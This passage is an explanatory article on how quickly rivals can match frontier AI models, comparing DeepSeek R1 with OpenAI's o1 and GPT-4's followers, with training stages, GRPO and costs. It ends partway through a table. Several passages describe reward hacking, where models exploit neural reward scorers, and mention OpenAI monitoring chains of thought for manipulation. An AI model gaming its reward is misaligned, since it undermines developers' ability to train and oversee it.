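# How Fast Rivals Can Copy a Frontier AI Model: Reasoning Post-Training, Pretraining and Theft

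## How frontier models are built and how a rival could get one

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The best known are large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which take in text and produce text. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each simulated neuron affects the next. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model and train it further, so governments and AI companies argue about how well developers should guard the weights, and at what cost.

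Some people argue that guarding frontier models achieves little because rivals soon catch up anyway. They usually cite reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer. OpenAI showed its first, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model of similar ability, R1, 130 days later. How well this example supports the argument depends on what DeepSeek had to build in that time and what it already had.

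### The training stages

Developers build a model in stages, and a rival who wants the same result has to obtain what each stage produces. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the usual sequence in *International AI Safety Report 2026* and note that the stages often overlap.

Developers begin by collecting text from across the internet, removing duplicates and harmful material, and adjusting the balance between topics and sources. Much of this work is manual. Few developers publish the resulting dataset or the code that produced it, but the Allen Institute for AI is an exception. *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on a family of fully open models, comes with a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text, from which the developers drew a training mix of about 6 trillion. A token is a word or a piece of one. RAND, the American research organisation, estimates in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024)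 that four tokens equal about three words.

During pretraining, the model predicts each next token in this text. An algorithm measures the error in these predictions and adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. At the frontier, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer is left with the training code and a first set of weights, called the base model. A base model has learned a great deal but only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and some facts about the calendar, much like a scraped web page. Tülu 3 405B, a model with post-training, answered the same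 prompt in two sentences.

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and the later stages. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for a phase that mixes general text with more specialised data, such as code, mathematics and text laid out as instructions. This phase is typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* by Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), its purpose is to strengthen mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long documents without losing general competence. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, compared with up to 5.9 trillion for pretraining. Training on long inputs used another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the size of the model.

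The Olmo 3 developers treat mid-training as part of making the base model, while Lambert lists it with the post-training techniques. The classification matters because mid-training data prepare the model for the reasoning training that follows, so someone who credits all of a model's reasoning to post-training may be crediting the wrong stage. It is cleaner to define a base model as the model after mid-training and before any fine-tuning.

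Post-training covers everything after pretraining, and Lambert divides it into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but on questions paired with good answers, so the model learns to respond to a question rather than continue the text. In preference tuning, developers collect comparisons between answers and train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. The newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass tests, and makes whatever led to correct attempts more likely. Because no person has to grade the attempts, developers can run RLVR on a very large scale, and much of the long working that reasoning models produce comes from it. At the end of post-training, the developer has the final weights,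 sets of problems and the programs that check them.

In deployment, the developer builds the model into a product. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat interface, web access and content processing. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Others let customers send in text and receive text back. Deployment produces usage records and software for running the model cheaply. It also lets anyone with an account, including competitors, see the model's outputs.

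Developers build up know-how at every stage. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems, and sorts them by whether they concern pretraining, post-training or running a finished model. Some can be explained aloud in a few sentences, while others take up tens of thousands of lines of code. They also differ in how visible they are from outside. Once o1 was public, anyone could see that reasoning models worked, but a subtle training trick may leave no trace in a model's answers. Some insights give an advantage for years, others only for weeks before someone else finds the same thing. How quickly a rival copies one technique is therefore a poor guide to how quickly it will copy another.

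### How much compute pretraining takes

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run performs. For language models there is a simple approximation, which Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation of a widely used database of AI models, sets out:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, which here means the weights, and D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per weight for each token. Making a prediction takes 2, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many, which adds another 4.

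Many recent models are mixtures of experts: the network consists partly of parallel blocks, and only a few of them work on any given token. N then counts the active parameters alone. Take an invented model with 10 billion parameters, of which 2 billion are active per token, and train it on 100 billion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹¹) = 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

Counting all 10 billion parameters would give a figure five times too high. Suppose also that a chip peaks at 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, within the 30–50% that Epoch AI gives as typical for large runs. One chip would then need 3 million seconds, or about 35 days, and a hundred chips would need a little over eight hours. RAND's figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, is thousands of chip-years.

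The rule covers one successful run and leaves out the failed runs and smaller experiments that preceded it. These are a large part of what separates a company that has trained a frontier model from one that has only read about it. The rule also fits reinforcement learning less well, because the model must first generate the attempts it learns from, which takes roughly 2 operations per active parameter per token.

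### Three routes to a rival's capability

The first way a company can match a competitor's model is to rebuild it independently, which means reaching the same capability through its own training, without using the competitor's weights or training on its outputs. According to RAND, this requires compute, data, and the algorithmic improvements that went into training.

A developer that builds a model independently can still know what others have done. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, studied how models like OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 spread to other developers. It found that publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped this up the most, and that access to compute was the main obstacle. Followers who know that something works have a better idea of where to spend their money, but they still have to get the chips.

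Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. In the original technique, the "student" learned from the probabilities the "teacher" assigned to each possible output. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the broader current usage, in which a developer sends a frontier model many prompts and trains on the replies, or has the frontier model judge the student's answers during reinforcement learning. Sokhansanj objects to calling this theft because the developer never sees the teacher's inner workings. Distillation can be cheap, but it needs an existing teacher that the distiller can query, so an outsider cannot distil a model that its developer keeps in-house. Bengio and colleagues conclude that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art.

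The remaining route is to steal the weights. According to RAND, the thief would then need only enough compute to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the layout of the network), which the thief might infer from the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish this from stealing know-how. Stolen weights can be used immediately, whereas know-how in effect speeds up a rebuild, so it helps only an actor with the chips, data and engineers to build a model. It may then help that actor build several generations of models.

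Rivals can mix these routes. A company may pretrain its own base model and then fine-tune it on answers from a competitor's model, and outsiders can't tell from the release date whether it did everything itself.

### The case against guarding weights

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage raises the argument as an objection to his own view: "didn't DeepSeek replicate o1 with just a few million dollars?" Dave Banerjee gives a conditional version in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, that frontier weights add little at the margin if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. The argument has the following steps.

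1. Rivals match frontier models within months, without stealing them.
2. A stolen model is worth only the time it saves the thief.
3. Therefore, delaying theft buys little.

If a rival would match a model on its own L months after release, but could steal the weights t months after release, theft saves it L − t months. Security that delays the theft by d months reduces that saving by d months, down to a minimum of zero. If the weights could be stolen on the day of release, even perfect security would delay the rival by only four months when L is 4, but by two years when L is 24.

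Counting from the release date favours the conclusion, since developers may use a model internally before they sell it, and a thief could take it then. Banerjee makes an exception for a stolen, unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research, because it could let a lagging country overtake the leader. A few months with such a model would matter more than the length of time suggests.

Writing after R1's release, Brundage judged that no company was more than a few months ahead of its nearest competitor, though he thought the American leaders were further ahead of DeepSeek than some commentators did, mainly because of compute. But he expected the next models to cost far more. He predicted that GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, was certain to overtake DeepSeek's models of the time once it had reinforcement learning at scale, though he allowed that DeepSeek's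 share of Chinese compute could grow quickly too. Rivals that matched one model quickly may therefore take longer to match a costlier one.

A more basic difficulty is that L need not be a single number. DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3, a base model it had already trained. *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, an early 2025 article from Second Thoughts, quotes two people in the field who attach the same condition to reproducing reasoning models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that several companies could produce models like R1 "as long as they're starting from a strong pretrained model". Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, thought OpenAI's o1 fairly easy to replicate "on top of a good base model". Neither was saying that the base model is quick to reproduce. The premise that rivals catch up within months may therefore hold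 for reasoning post-training but not for pretraining, and a thief who takes the final weights gets the results of both.

Lambert compares post-training to the work of a Formula 1 team, which starts the season with a chassis and then gains a lot of speed by improving everything around it. On this view, the base model sets most of the potential and post-training brings it out. The Allen Institute raised one small model's average benchmark score from 35 to 48 by changing little besides the post-training. Reasoning post-training was quick to copy in January 2025, but it may not stay that way. Lambert expects the comparison to fit less well as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, and Amodei called the period in which several companies could produce good reasoning models temporary.

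### What "replicated" can mean

People who say that DeepSeek replicated o1 may mean that R1 matched o1's benchmark scores, that DeepSeek used the same method, or that the two models were equally capable in general. One of these can be true without the others, so the lag depends on which one they mean.

Rethink Priorities counts a model as replicated only when a developer trains another from scratch with an identical architecture and its performance on the same benchmarks comes within 2% of the original. By that standard, GPT-3 went unreplicated for 23 months, until Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022. But DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. The 23-month gap partly reflects a lack of interest, because competitors able to copy GPT-3 exactly had little reason to. The seven-month gap is therefore more informative about how quickly a rival could match GPT-3's capability.

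The evidence on R1's method is less complete because OpenAI kept much of its own method secret. Amodei wrote that R1 essentially replicated what OpenAI had done. Both companies used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but Second Thoughts describes DeepSeek's algorithms as substantially simpler. Early users rated R1's general ability somewhat below o1's. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz rated the quality of its output slightly lower, and the policy analyst Dean Ball found it much weaker than o1 on legal and policy questions. It also handled follow-up questions and long documents less well. These are impressions from the first weeks, and some concern product features more than intelligence. Still, they are what one would expect if training on checkable problems had closed the gap faster in mathematics than elsewhere.

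In the argument about theft, matching a model means matching its general ability. A rival that steals the weights gets the original model, including any abilities that benchmarks don't measure, so one that has matched it only on a set of mathematics problems still has something to gain from theft.

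## The dates on which rivals matched o1 and GPT-4

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the first open-weight model that most observers considered to be on its level, 497 days later. Most of GPT-4's ability came from pretraining, and most of o1's improvement came from reinforcement learning. The two intervals are an unreliable measure of how long each stage takes to copy, because release dates leave out the work that both sides did beforehand, and a rival can match a model on one test while trailing it on another.

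### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, and published scores for the full o1, which it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says large-scale reinforcement learning taught the models to think productively before answering. Two charts show accuracy on AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rising steadily with more training and with more thinking time per problem. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training problems, the size of the model or how much compute it used.

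OpenAI published several of o1-preview's chains of thought as examples but hid the rest. Users saw only a summary, and competitors could not simply collect o1's reasoning and train on it. OpenAI wanted to keep the raw text free of training pressure so it could monitor it for signs of manipulation, and it preferred not to show such text to customers. It also listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons. Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind o1, compared the decision to withholding a frontier model's weights on Sequoia Capital's podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*.

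They did learn that the approach worked and roughly what the result looked like. Brown also said on the podcast that the team had long discussed how to make a model backtrack and correct itself, and that both habits emerged almost unprompted once the model could think for longer. Outsiders still had to guess at the method. In Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* at first described o1 as performing an online search for the user. By January 2025 he had dropped that idea, and *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* described o1 as an ordinary language model that learned its new behaviour from a great deal of reinforcement learning.

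### The first reasoning models from other companies

Six companies released reasoning models within six months of o1-preview.

| Date | Model | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI o1-preview | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | 69 |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba QwQ-32B-Preview | 77 |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI o1 (full version) | 84 |
| 19 December 2024 | Google Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 |
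| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 | 130 |
| 17 February 2025 | xAI Grok 3, with a reasoning mode | 158 |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 |

Most of these dates show when a company first offered a reasoning model, which is a lower bar than matching o1. Still, there were enough followers to show that DeepSeek was not a lone exception. Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a later interview with Brown, also describes DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as following shortly after o1. By contrast, no competitor released a model as good as GPT-4 in the first 165 days after its release.

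The shortest interval, 69 days, is for a model that matched o1-preview in mathematics and little else. DeepSeek (2024) announced that R1-Lite-Preview performed at o1-preview's level on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition problems. The company let users see the model's working and promised to release the weights later. *Reasoning Revealed*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model narrowly beat o1-preview on Codeforces, a programming contest site, by 1,450 rating points to 1,428. It trailed on graduate-level science questions, a second programming benchmark and logic puzzles. In the forum post *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, one user who tried the model that week reported that it equalled o1-preview at high-school competition mathematics but was noticeably worse than the original GPT-4, by then 20 months old,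 at understanding a short story.

### R1's scores against o1

DeepSeek's technical report on R1, *DeepSeek-R1* by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), compares it with the 17 December version of o1. The figures below are percentages, except the Codeforces rating.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 97.3 | 96.4 |
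| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| MMLU | General knowledge, multiple choice | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1 | 47.0 |

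The mathematics scores are effectively level, since a lead of 0.6 percentage points on a 15-question AIME paper is less than a tenth of a question. The test conditions also differed somewhat, because DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1's API from mainland China and used OpenAI's published scores instead of running the tests itself. Differences in testing can change scores considerably. For example, o1-preview has a Codeforces rating of 1,258 in OpenAI's announcement and 1,428 in the comparison with R1-Lite-Preview.

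R1's pretraining data may have included some of the test questions, or versions of them. Guo and colleagues removed passages that overlapped with the benchmarks, but they acknowledge that this filter misses paraphrases. Memorised answers can't explain R1's result on a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after the base model's data ended in July 2024, where it scored 78.8% against 67.6% for o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model.

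On science questions, R1 had probably not caught up even with the September preview, for which OpenAI reported 73.3% on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek's later choices may partly explain the shortfall. R1-Zero, an earlier version trained with reinforcement learning alone, scored 75.8%, level with o1. DeepSeek then added training to make the model's reasoning readable and its answers more useful, and the GPQA score fell.

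The largest gap is in factual recall. DeepSeek's V3, built on the same base model as R1 but without its reasoning training, scored 24.9% on SimpleQA, so R1's extra training added about five points. R1 still scored below GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, which scored 38.2%. One would expect this if a model learns most of its facts in pretraining.

R1 did better with human voters. On 24 January 2025 it shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the Chatbot Arena ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. Chatbot Arena ranks models by having people choose between two anonymous answers. It is fair to say that DeepSeek matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming within 130 days of the preview, and came close in much else. Counting from the release of the full o1 on 5 December, the interval is 46 days. But OpenAI had already announced a successor, o3, on 20 December,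 and Interconnects judged that o3 probably put the company ahead again.

### GPT-4's followers

For GPT-4, the gap depends even more on which follower is counted. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, 653 days after GPT-4. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, whose weights are not public, had reached GPT-4's level on common benchmarks by 4 March 2024, after 356 days. The 497 days for Llama 3.1 405B is therefore how long the public waited for weights of that quality, and a well-funded American laboratory needed less time.

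The 653 days for V3 overstate DeepSeek's lag, because V3 was better than GPT-4. In Guo and colleagues' tests, V3 beat the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on graduate-level science, by 59.1% to 49.9%, and on MATH-500, by 90.2% to 74.6%. The interval between GPT-4o and V3 is 227 days, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training compute, and both models had been through post-training, so nobody can say how much of that time went into reproducing a pretraining run.

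The release lag for a general-purpose model ranges from about seven to 21 months, depending on which pair of models is compared. All of these lags are longer than R1's 130 days, but the often-quoted contrast between four months and nearly two years uses the pair with the longest lag.

### Counting from internal dates

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before release. Llama 3.1 405B matched it about 23 months after training ended, and DeepSeek-V3 did so after about 28 months.

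The history of o1 is harder to date. In November 2023, *Fortune* relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery shortly before the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman (Hetzner, 2023). Reuters had not seen the letter, but an anonymous source told it that a new model called Q* could solve certain mathematical problems when given vast computing resources. In July 2024, Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) identified a project named Strawberry as the current version of Q*, and the o1 researchers later confirmed to Sequoia Capital that Strawberry was o1's code name.

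| Leader and follower | Days from release | Days from earliest internal date |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview to R1-Lite-Preview | 69 | 363 |
| o1-preview to R1 | 130 | 424 |
| GPT-4 to Llama 3.1 405B | 497 | about 690–720 |
| GPT-4 to V3 | 653 | about 850–880 |

The two GPT-4 intervals are four to five times as long as R1's when measured by release date, but only about 1.6 to 2.1 times as long when measured by internal date.

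However, the internal dates mark different stages of the two models' development. In August 2022 OpenAI had a trained GPT-4, whereas in November 2023 it had, at most, an early result that pointed towards o1. OpenAI has not said when it finished training o1-preview. An internal document that journalists saw in May 2024 described teams as still working on Strawberry, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name 'Strawberry'* (2024). If OpenAI finished the model between May and September, R1 followed four to nine months later. That range is a fairer comparison with the 23 months for Llama 3.1 405B, and the difference is still large.

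A thief who took GPT-4 in August 2022 would have had it for almost two years before anyone could download an equivalent. Stealing the full o1 would also have given a thief a head start, though a shorter one. OpenAI published scores for a version of it on 12 September 2024, 84 days before customers got the model.

### When DeepSeek began

DeepSeek had developed part of R1's training method before OpenAI announced o1. The reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), first appeared in a DeepSeek paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. Guo and colleagues credit Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO and introducing automatic rewards for mathematics problems. R1 took more than 11 months if counted from the February 2024 paper.

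It is less clear when DeepSeek began working toward the long chains of thought that distinguish a reasoning model. The team could have started before September 2024, perhaps prompted by the reports about Q*, or it could have adapted existing tools once o1 was public. It is implausible that DeepSeek started from scratch after o1's release, because it would have had to choose a method, test it, train R1-Lite-Preview and put it online in 69 days. A company that already had the algorithm and the reward programs could do that far more easily. DeepSeek also ran trials on a 30-billion-parameter model before scaling up to R1. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which, if true, would have saved some of this work.

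DeepSeek made R1 from V3's base version, whose training data run to July 2024, so pretraining cannot have ended before then. DeepSeek released R1 only 25 days after V3. The 130 days between o1-preview and R1 therefore measure how long a company took to add reasoning when it was already completing a base model that could compete with GPT-4o. OpenAI released o1-preview 548 days after GPT-4, and DeepSeek released R1 678 days after GPT-4.

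### Why two cases cannot give a general rate

The dates fit the explanation that reasoning post-training is quicker to copy than pretraining, but they also fit others. Competitors had more chips and more experienced staff in late 2024 than in early 2023, so they may have become faster at copying everything. DeepSeek may have been unusually close behind when o1 appeared. And because o1's gains were largest where answers are easy to check, a follower could measure exactly how far behind it was. Separating these explanations would require cases of the opposite kind, such as a large pretraining advance that rivals tried to copy in 2025. Estimating a rate would require many releases scored on a common index.

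R1 is also not a random example, because it became famous for coming so soon after o1. A technique that competitors failed to reproduce would attract less attention, and if its owner kept it secret, outsiders might not know it existed.

Unlike the leader, every follower also starts out knowing that the result is possible. Brown told Sequoia Capital that o1 rested on years of research, much of which "didn't actually pan out". DeepSeek could skip at least some of those dead ends. Interconnects argues that a new training recipe seldom protects its owner for long, because leaks or proof that it works tend to spread the knowledge, much as publicity did for GPT-3.

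Yet GPT-4 was a public proof of concept too, and its followers still needed a year or more. Brown said that after GPT-2 it was fairly clear that more data and more chips would produce something much better, but OpenAI still took years to get to GPT-4. Even when followers know that a method works, the amount of work left varies enormously. For R1, the two main training runs took about 198 and 80 hours once DeepSeek had its base model and a tested method.

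## Published reports on reasoning post-training and its cost

DeepSeek has published the method it used to train R1 and part of the training cost. The main account is its technical report, *DeepSeek-R1*. Guo, Yang and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in *Nature* in September 2025.

### R1-Zero

DeepSeek first made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model. It skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked answers because it hypothesized that human examples would limit the kinds of reasoning the model could discover. It used a short template to tell the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, but gave no guidance on how to reason.

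At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program scored all 512 answers, and the algorithm adjusted the weights to make the better ones more likely. Over 10,400 steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers.

The score had two parts with equal weight, and neither depended on whether the reasoning was sound. The accuracy reward depended only on the result. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with a reference answer, and for code, it ran the model's solution against test cases. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes this reward as 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for any other. The format reward depended on whether the model had put its reasoning between the markers.

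DeepSeek chose not to use neural networks to score answers to reasoning problems. In long training runs, a model tends to find answers that such a network scores higher than they deserve, a problem known as reward hacking. Retraining the network to prevent this would have taken more compute and complicated the training process.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. OpenAI's researchers had seen similar behavior emerge in o1.

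### How GRPO turns scores into training

The algorithm, GRPO, adjusts the weights to maximise this quantity:

J(θ) = E [ (1/G) Σᵢ ( min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ ) − βDᵢ ) ]

The symbols have the following meanings.

- θ is the set of weights in training, and E is an average over questions and the answers sampled for them.
- q is a question, oᵢ is the i-th answer to it, and G is the number of answers in the group (16 for R1-Zero).
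- ρᵢ = π_new(oᵢ given q) / π_old(oᵢ given q). Here π_old is the probability of the answer under the model that wrote it, and π_new is its probability under the current weights. A ratio of 2 means the answer has become twice as likely.
- Aᵢ is the advantage, which measures how much better the answer scored than the rest of its group.
- ε limits how far one round of training can go. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range.
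- Dᵢ measures how far the model has drifted from a reference model. It equals x − log x − 1, where x is the answer's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current one. It is zero when the two agree.
- β sets how heavily drift counts. DeepSeek used 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps.

If r₁ to r_G are the rewards for the answers in a group, the advantage is:

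Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers to a question and only the first is correct. If all four follow the required format, the format reward is the same for each and cancels out, which leaves accuracy rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely. If three of the four had been correct, each correct answer would have had an advantage of only 0.58, so training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare.

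If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs problems that the model solves sometimes but not always. The base model must already be able to solve some of the problems, and a stronger base model needs new, harder ones.

The older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model being trained, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and compute. DeepSeek compared the two on a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at mathematics with its usual settings but came close after DeepSeek tuned one of them. GRPO mainly made training cheaper and easier to get right. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark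 Paper* (2025) called R1 "quite influential" in the field.

Some of the settings would have been hard for outsiders to guess. In R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, ε was 10, a value nobody could have inferred from o1's answers. At that value, the limit took effect only once a good answer had become more than 11 times as likely. DeepSeek found that a low limit stopped the model from learning from many tokens, while a higher one could make training unstable.

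### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and switched between English and Chinese partway through. DeepSeek had trained it only on reasoning problems, so it was poor at most other tasks. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from V3's base model and trained it in four stages.

1. **Cold start.** R1-Zero wrote solutions to thousands of problems, and DeepSeek kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some in a more natural, first-person style, a language model rewrote others to match, and annotators checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on these examples.
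2. **Reasoning reinforcement learning.** This repeated R1-Zero's training with an extra reward for keeping to one language. The extra reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek accepted the loss for the sake of readability.
3. **Rejection sampling.** The resulting model wrote several answers to each of a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks, for a total of 804,745, and fine-tuned the base model on them.
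4. **Mixed reinforcement learning.** The last stage combined checkable problems with general requests, for which neural reward models judged helpfulness and harmlessness. It ran for 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400, because longer use led to reward hacking.

Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage. In the table, IF-Eval measures whether a model follows instructions about format, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses an AI judge to compare answers to general requests. All scores are percentages except the Codeforces rating.

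| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 1,444 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After cold start | 59.0 | 1,534 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After reasoning reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 1,687 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After fine-tuning on 804,745 examples | 78.1 | 1,746 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 2,029 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero was within two points of the final model on AIME. The later stages mostly made the model more useful for other work, and the cold start temporarily lowered its mathematics score by 19 points. DeepSeek calls the last stage's gains in code and mathematics marginal, although the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points.

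In the third stage, DeepSeek returned to the base model, so R1 learned from text written by the model that had just been through reinforcement learning but did not keep that model's weights. The 804,745 examples average 5,355 tokens, about 4.3 billion in total, and fine-tuning on them took a fresh copy of the base model to 78.1% on AIME. V3's pretraining needed 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, where a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. At that speed, DeepSeek's two or three passes over the data would take roughly 1,600 to 2,300 GPU-hours. Finding good solutions therefore took far more computing than learning from them, and a company that could get such text elsewhere would avoid most of that computing.

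### What DeepSeek tried without success

DeepSeek lists two approaches it abandoned. The first was a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the result. DeepSeek found it hard to define what counts as a step and harder still to judge whether one was correct. Automatic labelling was unreliable, and labelling by hand would not scale. The reward model was also open to reward hacking. It helped pick the best of several finished answers, but not enough to justify the extra compute in training.

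DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, which explores many possible continuations and follows the promising ones. The number of possible continuations grows far faster in text than in Go, so DeepSeek capped the search, but the model then got stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also relied on a second model to estimate which partial solutions were promising, and DeepSeek could not train it well enough for repeated rounds to bring steady improvement.

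Early experiments with smaller models failed as well: their answers grew longer and more repetitive, and their AIME scores did not improve.

DeepSeek cautions that its failures do not prove these approaches unworkable. The approaches were natural to try in late 2024, when outsiders were still guessing how o1 worked. R1 is cheaper to copy than o1 was because a developer who began after January 2025 could read that the simple method was enough.

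### What the training cost

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the cost of the base model, and *DeepSeek-R1* that of the reasoning post-training that followed. Both costs are based on an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for an H800, the Nvidia chip that DeepSeek used.

| Work | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer inputs | 119,000 | $238,000 |
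| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3: total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1: total added** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

R1's added training cost 5.3% as much as training V3, its base model. The objection Brundage addresses, that DeepSeek replicated o1 for "just a few million dollars", therefore combines the two costs, and nearly all of that money paid for the base model.

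These sums cover only the training that DeepSeek counts towards the finished models. The V3 total excludes earlier research and trial runs. The R1 total excludes preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which ran on older A100 chips, and has no entry for abandoned approaches. Neither total includes salaries, although R1 had 18 core contributors and more than 100 others, as well as annotators. A rental price is also a poor guide to the investment a company must make before it can start. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for R1 and a cluster of 2,048 for V3. Since both totals leave out research, the true ratio could be higher or lower than one to nineteen.

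Outsiders can check some of this. The GPU-hours match the hardware DeepSeek describes, since 512 chips running for 198 hours give 101,376 GPU-hours. Anyone can download the weights and test R1's scores. For the *Nature* publication, DeepSeek let outside scientists examine the models, which Science News calls rare for an AI company. Other researchers have tried the recipe on smaller models.

Outsiders cannot check how many runs DeepSeek discarded or everything that went into the training data. Along with the weights, Guo and colleagues list only "data samples" among what they released. Outsiders also cannot infer from R1's cost what OpenAI spent on o1. The $294,000 is good evidence that a company with a model like V3 and a tested recipe can add reasoning cheaply, but poor evidence of what the recipe cost to develop.

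### Growth in reinforcement learning since R1

Developers have since spent more on this stage, though they disclose the increase in units that are hard to compare.

| Date | Model | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
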